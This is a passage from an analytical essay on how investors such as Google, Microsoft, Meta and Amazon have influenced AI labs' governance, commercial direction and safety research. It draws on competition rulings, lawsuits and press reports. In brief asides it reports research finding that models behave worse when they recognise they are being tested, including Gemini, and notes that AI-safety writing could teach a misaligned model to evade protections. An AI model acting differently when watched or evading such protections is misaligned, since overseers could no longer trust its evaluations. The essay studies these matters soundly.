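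- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** Microsoft admitted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The CMA found a "high" level of influence but not control. It took account of OpenAI's new investors and its greater freedom to buy computing elsewhere.
- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** The CMA said that consultation rights, computing contracts and distribution agreements could all contribute to material influence. It didn't decide whether Amazon had it, because Anthropic's UK revenue was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant UK market.
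- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** According to Silicon Republic, the CMA reviewed internal documents and concluded that Google did not have material influence. Data Phoenix reports that Anthropic's UK revenue was also too low for a review.

The two Anthropic decisions are now out of date. When the FTC's report came out in January 2025, press reports put Anthropic's cloud commitments at $4 billion or more to Amazon and $3 billion or more to Google. Those minimums are now about 27 and 40 times as large, respectively. Anthropic also almost certainly earns enough in the UK now to meet the revenue test. But it has more suppliers and much higher revenue, which make it less dependent on any one company in some ways, so a new review would not necessarily find material influence.

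The CMA's Microsoft decision gives the best evidence that a lab can depend on an investor that has little formal control over it. Microsoft had few governance rights, had not used its right to appoint a director, and had no seat on OpenAI's board. But the CMA concluded that Microsoft could use OpenAI's need for computing to put significant pressure on the lab. It also found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

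OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides which models to develop and how to divide resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. It said this during a merger investigation, when it had an interest in appearing independent. The CMA also wrote in its summary of the partnership that OpenAI decides what research to pursue. But OpenAI later gave the CMA examples of Microsoft's leverage over critical inputs. OpenAI's two accounts are compatible, because a lab can be free to divide its computing power as it likes while another company influences how much it has.

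The CMA was investigating competition, so its published examples concern products, partnerships and computing. None involves a change to a safety project, but this is only weak evidence that no such change occurred, because the CMA had little reason to look for one and deleted many details at the companies' request.

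## DeepMind under Google and Scale AI under Meta

Google has owned all of DeepMind since 2014, so it has never had to rely on the indirect pressure that Microsoft could put on OpenAI. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI labs and tests their models, is an intermediate case because Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in it and hired its chief executive in June 2025.

### The conditions of the 2014 sale

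DeepMind had plenty of cash when Google offered to buy it, so its founders could bargain over the terms. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the $600 million sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. One source said all three founders sat on the board, but its membership was still secret in 2019. Google also promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Turner, a former member of the lab's safety team.

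The agreement protected a technology that did not yet exist, and DeepMind's existing projects seem to have had much less protection. In November 2018, Google announced a new health division. Five days later, the public learned that the division would absorb DeepMind Health, which was developing an app to warn doctors when patients got worse. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that everyone had agreed to combine the work and that the project would get more resources. Google's reorganisation is still the obvious cause of the move, although the project continued under new managers. Hodson found that Google had otherwise interfered little, even though DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 alone.

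### The attempt to leave

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wanted more protection than the agreement gave them. They persuaded Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI, to pledge $1 billion toward making DeepMind independent. Lawyers and bankers then pressed Google for three years to let the lab go, according to Axios, which cites Mallaby's biography. DeepMind lost roughly $360 million in 2017, so the pledge would have covered less than three years of losses at that rate. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed other investors, quite possibly including a cloud company.

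The founders also proposed a nonprofit legal structure for DeepMind. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). A council of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the lab's work instead, and it was unclear what had become of the 2014 board.

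The refusal did not itself change any research, but it left DeepMind without a legal way to resist later changes. Turner recounts that Hassabis came to prefer personal trust and a say in decisions over a governance board, because he thought a board might not do the right thing in a crisis. Turner objects that an executive faces the same pressures as a board, but with less transparency and a financial interest in the company.

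### From research lab to maker of Gemini

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. DeepMind had operated largely independently until then, according to Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and Google feared for its search business. The combined lab went on to build Gemini, Google's competing family of models. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, quotes a former engineer who said people who thought they had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products.

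Competition explains why DeepMind turned to chatbots when it did, but Google decided how DeepMind would respond. An independent DeepMind might also have built a chatbot, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell them to pay for research. But it would have had no search business to defend and more freedom not to build one.

The clearest case of a team closing involves AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind it. Some of the researchers moved to Gemini, and others to related work such as enzyme design and genomics. Google's commercial priorities may have caused this, but AlphaFold had also done much of what its creators set out to do.

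Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), he told staff that he wanted time to focus on the "big picture" as AGI approached. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the lab and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

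The takeover studies found that many inventors leave after an acquisition, but at DeepMind departures became a serious problem much later. In the second quarter of 2023, the lab hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Staff told Nolan that the causes included low morale, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in labs that were about to go public. Google's ownership contributes to the last cause, because a wholly owned lab can't offer such shares.

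Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis stepped back. Dean started a company called Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor and its cloud provider. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean expected the new company to have more freedom to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He therefore seems to have expected more independence with Google as an investor than as an employer.

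### Papers that come out late or not at all

Publishing at DeepMind was difficult even before the merger. Researchers complained to Hodson about layers of internal approval, which the lab thought it needed to avoid frightening the public about AGI.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had adopted stricter publication rules. It would hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had also held back work that showed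 Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

If the report is right, DeepMind delayed some results and withheld others, mainly to keep competitors from using them. Any lab that sells a chatbot has this motive, whoever owns it. But DeepMind had a chatbot to protect because Google had put it in charge of one, so Google was at least an indirect cause. Commercial advantage is a weaker explanation for withholding the findings about OpenAI, since Google would presumably gain if customers learned of a competitor's flaws.

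The rules' effect on safety research is harder to judge. DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety in the same week as the *Financial Times* report (Axios, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). The safety team has also published findings that are unflattering to Google. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists one paper reporting that models may behave worse when they recognise a test, a problem the team noticed in Gemini. However, a list of published papers can't include any that DeepMind suppressed. Most of the team's recent experiments on debate remain unpublished, possibly because they are unfinished.

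Safety information about products has also come out late. Fortune reported that in August 2025, British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The weapons pledge

Google adopted AI principles in 2018 after staff protested against a Pentagon contract. The principles ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both prohibitions in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

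In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. Turner had drafted a 25-page alternative with contract limits and a review body. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment. Turner resigned in June.

Hassabis told staff that the principles had not changed and that Google still considered whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner replies that a promise to decide case by case is not a principle. He also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so these reviews do sometimes block military work.

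OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals with the Pentagon. Since these companies have different owners, government pressure and competition explain Google's deal better than its ownership of DeepMind does. The Pentagon had told all its AI suppliers in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" within 180 days. But Google had dropped its prohibitions eleven months earlier, so that demand can't explain why it dropped them.

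Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions, even though Google, Amazon and Microsoft all hold shares in it. DeepMind could not refuse on its own because Google held the contract. This difference between a minority stake and full ownership concerns the use of finished models, not research. There is no sign that the deal ended a safety project or changed its aim, although the safety team lost a researcher over it.

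### Safety research inside Google

DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, when it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who counts as a member. In December 2025 its head, Rohin Shah, told the podcast host Wiblin that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Shah added that the company had paid for a safety team for years without having to.

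In 2024, Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what protections it should add. The second version covered misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the third added harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 created a category for less severe risks, with lighter requirements. Shah and Farquhar say that teams across Google now work on the framework, and that it led them to prepare protections well before models needed them. These protections include probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse and required complex changes to Google's systems.

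Google could still change the framework, as it changed the weapons pledge. But Shah doesn't think safety researchers should push for binding commitments, because the best methods change. For example, a few years ago many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety, but many now want to remove it from the training data, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade the researchers' protections.

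The team's research aims have changed more than its size would suggest. The team used to avoid working on Gemini's current problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now works closely with the Gemini developers to get safety methods into the product. Shah and Farquhar give scientific reasons for the change. They argue that today's models may resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so methods that work on Gemini may work on those models too, and that there may be little time to develop other methods.

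These reasons are plausible, but they also suit a company that wants its researchers to improve its main product. Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than look for an ideal method and write a paper about it. A team at an independent lab might have made the same choice, but it would not have had Gemini to work on. Google's ownership therefore probably influenced the team's new aim, and may have made its research more useful. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents inside the company, which outside researchers could not have done.

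Scientific judgement better explains a change in the team's interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. The team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. It moved most of its effort elsewhere after the method gave mostly negative results on practical tasks. The poor results came first and the researchers kept working on safety, as one would expect if Google had not influenced the decision.

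Shah advises outsiders to treat AI companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so the company makes only a few safety changes at a time. This is closer to Seru's account of a head office that struggles to judge unusual research than to a killer acquisition. Shah works for Google, but he also told Wiblin that the company could do many more things to improve safety.

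### Scale AI's customers leave

Scale sold training data to Google, OpenAI and Meta. According to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, it was also one of the main outside companies that tested large technology companies' chatbots, including by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab.

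Google had provided nearly 20% of Scale's revenue. It paused several projects with Scale after the deal, according to AllMind's *Meta's Scale AI deal has clients like Google halting projects*. A company that prepares a lab's training data can learn what the lab is trying to improve, and Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes concerns that Meta would learn its competitors' plans. Google would have had no such concern if a pension fund had bought the same 49%, so Scale probably lost this work because the investor was Meta. It is less clear that Meta's investment caused OpenAI's departure, because OpenAI said it had been winding down its work with Scale over the previous six to twelve months.

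A month after the investment, Scale cut 14% of its staff, or about 200 people, according to Field's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. In a memo quoted in OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*, interim chief executive Jason Droege blamed rapid hiring, bureaucracy and "shifts in market demand". The explanations overlap, since losing customers is a shift in demand and overhiring makes it harder to absorb. AllMind's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal* reports that Droege also told staff and customers that Scale remained independent and was not closing. A spokesperson said it was well funded and still hiring, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*.

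The layoff figures don't separate safety evaluators from other staff. However, a company can't easily test an unreleased chatbot for a customer that no longer trusts it with confidential information, so some of Scale's testing for Meta's competitors probably ended, without any instruction from Meta. Meta's lack of voting rights made little difference here, because Scale's customers competed with Meta and could leave. Meta also didn't need voting rights to hire Scale's chief executive.

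Scale's competitors quickly pursued its customers, so other companies may have taken over much of the testing. The labs' models would then get about as much scrutiny as before, but from evaluators with less experience with those models.

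## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has held a financial interest in OpenAI since 2019, so their partnership is the longest record of how a strategic investor affects a lab it doesn't own. It is also the best documented, because Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, sued both companies. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to fund, and that Microsoft had knowingly assisted them.

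The case made public emails, contracts and private notes that outsiders would not normally see. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim against Microsoft go to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). In May, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft (*OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, Law360). The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had helped draw OpenAI away from its mission.

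GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warns that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. If anything, this selection should exaggerate Microsoft's influence.

### The investments of 2019 to 2023

In 2016, Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing in return for publicity. In 2017, it turned down a much larger request because the deal would have lost too much money. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. A year later, Scott wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried" that Google was ahead in training models, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used the email to argue for investing. The finance chief, Amy Hood, expected Microsoft to earn far more from cloud sales than from the investment itself.

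By 2022, Microsoft also wanted to avoid depending on OpenAI. In April of that year, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power.

The judge's order sets out what Microsoft paid and the most it could receive in return.

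| Date | Investment | Maximum return | Main commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; exclusive right to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Wider rights again |

The three maximum returns add up to $92 billion. Microsoft was aiming for that same return in early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft was evidently planning for OpenAI to become a very large business, and the caps that OpenAI presented as a limit on investors' profits were too high to discourage that plan.

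Microsoft had several ways to press for this. Its $1 billion was 85% of the money that outside partners had put into OpenAI's new company, which gave it an effective veto over mergers, changes of structure and payments to investors, but not over research budgets. According to Nadella's testimony, reported by Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. It is entitled in future to place one for every ten OpenAI employees.

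The prospect of further investment from Microsoft seems to have mattered most to OpenAI. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI must hit the target to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business for corporate customers. This is the best evidence from the case that Microsoft pulled OpenAI toward products. However, Murati was reporting Altman's account of what Microsoft's executives said, and a chief executive who wants more sales has a reason to say that the investor insists on them. A financial investor could have set the same target.

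The effects on safety work were mixed. The 2019 contract barred OpenAI from open-sourcing the licensed model for a year, which would have limited study by outside researchers. But OpenAI had already become less open before Microsoft invested. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

Dario Amodei, who led the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, told the podcast host Lex Fridman in 2024 that they did not leave because of Microsoft's first investment, which came soon before their departure. He said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. Microsoft's later money may have helped safety research. Six months after the $10 billion investment, OpenAI announced its largest commitment of computing power to that research.

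### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says they did this well before any regulation required it. In 2022, Microsoft tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that Microsoft denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

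Earlier reports had left it unclear which model Microsoft was testing. Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have used Bing's chatbot, code-named Sydney, months before it became notorious in the United States. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models", so the early complaints alone don't show that Indian users were talking to GPT-4.

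Microsoft wanted to improve its search engine, which competed with Google's. It did not have to persuade OpenAI of anything, because it had a licence to the technology and a product that could use it. A pension fund with the same stake would not have had the licence or the product.

No safety project ended as a result, and Microsoft says the board did review GPT-4. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She worried about the precedent, because a company that skips reviews of fairly safe models may also skip reviews of more dangerous ones.

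The test may have been a product team's mistake, but Microsoft seems to have been in more of a hurry than OpenAI. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, describes reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft before Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot. Shortly after the launch, Microsoft had to limit how many replies a user could get in one session.

OpenAI's own leaders did not always insist on the reviews either. According to AI Directory, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Pressure to release products quickly or a weak review process could explain both this case and the one in India, but Microsoft's conduct in India can't explain this one.

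### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the four other directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Altman and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions that were bad for developing AGI safely. Windows Central lists the India test among the possible reasons for the firing, since Altman had met with the directors without telling them about it. OpenAI's lawyer disputes the allegations.

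Microsoft learned of Altman's firing 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Nadella wanted above all to keep OpenAI's staff from going to a competitor. He testified that the directors never explained the firing, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to The American Bazaar.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, so it used job offers as leverage. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, and on Sunday night Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that taking on the staff would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the OpenAI shares they would lose. Hundreds of employees said they would move to Microsoft. Sutskever then voted with the rest of the board to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

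Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of the staff had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. They had their own reasons, including loyalty to Altman and shares that were about to lose much of their value. But their threat was more convincing once they all had jobs to go to at Microsoft. Semafor argues that Microsoft blocked Altman's removal by threatening to hire the staff. The timing supports this, although the staff might have forced the board to give way without Microsoft.

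Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was so powerful because Microsoft combined the roles that make an investment strategic. It had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the researchers could have carried on with much the same work. A pension fund could not have made the offer, and researchers who joined another technology company would have had to leave their models behind.

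Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Altman texted Nadella and Scott to ask whether particular candidates were acceptable. Scott replied "strong strong no" to one candidate, whom GeekWire identified from a less redacted version of the messages as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought putting Altman's future in the hands of the economist Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway.

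The crisis affected safety oversight more than research. Two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. McCauley testified that OpenAI had a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra. Future directors had also learned that if they dismissed the chief executive, the company's staff might leave for its largest investor.

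The UK's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI over the sixteen months after OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis. It found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* concludes that the outcome of the crisis expanded Microsoft's control, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

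### The observer seat

After the crisis, Microsoft wanted to avoid another surprise, and the new board gave it an observer seat. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. Competition regulators in several countries were examining the partnership at the time, which gave Microsoft another reason to leave.

OpenAI closed its main long-term safety team while Microsoft had an observer seat on its board. This is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the decision, because boards seldom decide whether to close individual research teams and an observer has no vote. Microsoft could also learn about OpenAI's plans from employees it had embedded at OpenAI and from regular meetings with OpenAI's managers, and both continued after it gave up the seat.

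### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by that July, the team would get 20 over four years, an average of 5 a year. Computing secured later would not count, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. OpenAI could also have kept the promise by supplying most of the 20 units in the fourth year.

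The team lasted ten months. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never supplied the computing power it had promised and that its leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sutskever, who left at about the same time, later testified that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". OpenAI disbanded the team soon after Sutskever left and said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

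Microsoft's interest in this dispute came mostly from its share of OpenAI's revenue, since it sold OpenAI the computing whether researchers or customers used it. Suppose a block of computing cost OpenAI $10 and could earn $20 from customers. If Microsoft's share of revenue were 15%, it would earn $3 more when the block served customers than when it ran safety experiments, and its profit from the cloud sale would be the same either way. Microsoft would therefore have preferred OpenAI to serve customers, but much less strongly than OpenAI did, since OpenAI would keep the other $17.

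Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so it also influenced how much computing OpenAI had. OpenAI was badly short of it in early 2023. Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people. A larger supply would have made the promise to Superalignment easier to keep. But the shortage does not explain why OpenAI gave the chips it had to other teams. OpenAI told the UK authority that it alone decided how to divide its computing between safety work and products.

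The board crisis may have had a larger effect. Sutskever was both the team's most senior advocate and one of the directors who fired Altman. After Altman returned with Microsoft's help, Sutskever was in a poor position to argue for more chips. Microsoft would then be an indirect cause of the team's decline, even if nobody at Microsoft considered how the team would be affected.

OpenAI kept closing safety teams after Microsoft gave up its observer seat. In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). Campbell, who worked on that team, testified that she left because she saw no chance to continue that kind of work elsewhere in the company. She had watched OpenAI become less interested in research and more interested in products.

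Fortune also reports that Altman rebuked Toner, while she was a director, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. This is a clear case of pressure on someone who published awkward research, but Altman was protecting OpenAI's own reputation, and Microsoft's influence isn't needed to explain it.

### The restructuring and the looser partnership

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to become a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Microsoft's Michael Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" but that its 2019 approval rights covered the change. OpenAI was in a weak position because a funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. By refusing approval, Microsoft could have blocked both the restructuring and the funding.

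Microsoft used this position to bargain over its share of the company and its access to technology. Its advisers valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's advisers valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would give Microsoft a larger share for the money it had invested. Microsoft also got the limit on its returns removed and gained rights to technology that OpenAI might build after reaching AGI.

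The change to the AGI terms matters most for safety. Under the earlier contracts, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would lose access to future models. Now an independent panel must confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 regardless. The nonprofit's directors therefore lost a way to deny an investor access to a very powerful system. This changes who can use the results of research. GeekWire's account contains no sign that Microsoft asked to change the research itself.

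David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up a lot of value in both the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly checking what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered only that it could have had more. If the nonprofit spent even a small part of that sum on safety, it could pay for far more research than OpenAI did before Microsoft invested.

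The partnership has loosened further since then. OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment in April that makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. New products will still normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

The cap could make Microsoft more willing to accept safety delays. If OpenAI would reach the cap before 2030 even after pausing a model, the pause would only postpone some of Microsoft's income. Otherwise, Microsoft would permanently lose its share of the missed sales. In either case, Microsoft would still lose cloud sales unless it could rent the computers to someone else.

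A looser partnership also allows a rough test of Microsoft's influence. If Microsoft was the main constraint on OpenAI's safety research, OpenAI should put more computing power and staff into that research as Microsoft's influence weakens. If it doesn't, its leaders' own priorities are the more likely cause. The test is only rough because OpenAI has taken money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in the meantime and may soon have public shareholders to satisfy too.

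### Who chose the commercial course?

OpenAI's leaders were thinking about profits well before Microsoft invested. Brockman wrote in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and that November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wondered whether OpenAI's large donors knew, because he couldn't imagine they had funded an open research effort so that its members could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

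The order of events therefore supports the view that OpenAI's leaders chose a commercial course and then found an investor who suited it. Altman's later messages also fit this view. In February 2021, during talks over the second investment, he told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". A year later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's formal control of the business.

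But OpenAI's leaders had a limited choice of investors, because few could have supplied both the money and the supercomputers. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The founders' interest in wealth does not disprove his claim, because they could still have been right about what their research would cost. Campbell accepted at the trial that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

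Microsoft's influence is easier to see after OpenAI came to depend on it. A revenue target tied to the next investment probably made OpenAI build its sales business sooner than it otherwise would have. In January 2023, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and said sooner was best, although OpenAI already hoped to be ready by the end of that month. When the directors tried to change the company's leadership in 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made that much harder. OpenAI's leaders seem to have chosen the company's direction, while Microsoft gave them a financial reason to move faster and helped prevent the board from changing course.

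The evidence that Microsoft directly redirected safety research is much weaker. In the court documents that GeekWire describes, Microsoft presses OpenAI about revenue, subscriptions and directors, but does not ask it to close a safety team or give one fewer chips. Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to show the jury such a request if they had found one. But their case was about a charity's purpose and did not depend on one, so its absence is not conclusive.

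## Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google have much less formal power over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring and had rights to its technology. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, and Fortune (2026) reports that a contract also caps Google's stake at 15%. If either company influences the lab, it probably does so by persuading Anthropic's managers, using its position as a supplier, or going to the government.

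In four episodes in 2026, Anthropic's safety commitments conflicted with commercial or political interests. For each, it helps to ask what the investors wanted, how they could press for it, what changed at Anthropic, and what else could explain the change.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon demanded that suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused because it would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Hegseth said the label would require government contractors to drop Anthropic's technology from every part of their business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over work outside defence contracts.

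The lost contract mattered much less to Anthropic than the label. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts the contract at about $200 million, or 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters) reports that revenue was then running at about $19 billion a year, about 80% of it from businesses. If the label reduced those business sales by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $760 million a year, nearly four times the value of the contract.

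Investors mainly wanted Anthropic to avoid the label. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the dispute with Amazon's Andy Jassy. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Reuters reported that investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Reuters doesn't report that any investor asked Amodei to drop the limits. But the Pentagon was demanding that he drop them, so Anthropic could easily have taken a request to settle as a request to give way.

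Amazon had conflicting interests in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon would lose as both a supplier and a shareholder if Anthropic's sales fell. But Amazon also supplies the Pentagon, and Anthropic's classified work had gone through Amazon's cloud. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the lab came up in a meeting with Hegseth. A pension fund with the same stake would have had no defence business to protect, and it probably wouldn't have met Hegseth.

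Other backers also kept quiet in public, though not necessarily because they disagreed with Anthropic. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence, and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse. Albergotti doesn't name either investor, so it isn't clear whether Jassy was following such a request.

On 4 March, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia expressed concern in a letter about the Pentagon using a supply-chain designation to settle a contract dispute. The letter did not mention Anthropic, and it let both companies object without defending Anthropic under their own names. However, it is weak evidence of investors' loyalty, because Apple and OpenAI also belong to the group. OpenAI had just made its own classified deal with the Pentagon, and every technology company that sells to the government has a reason to oppose such penalties.

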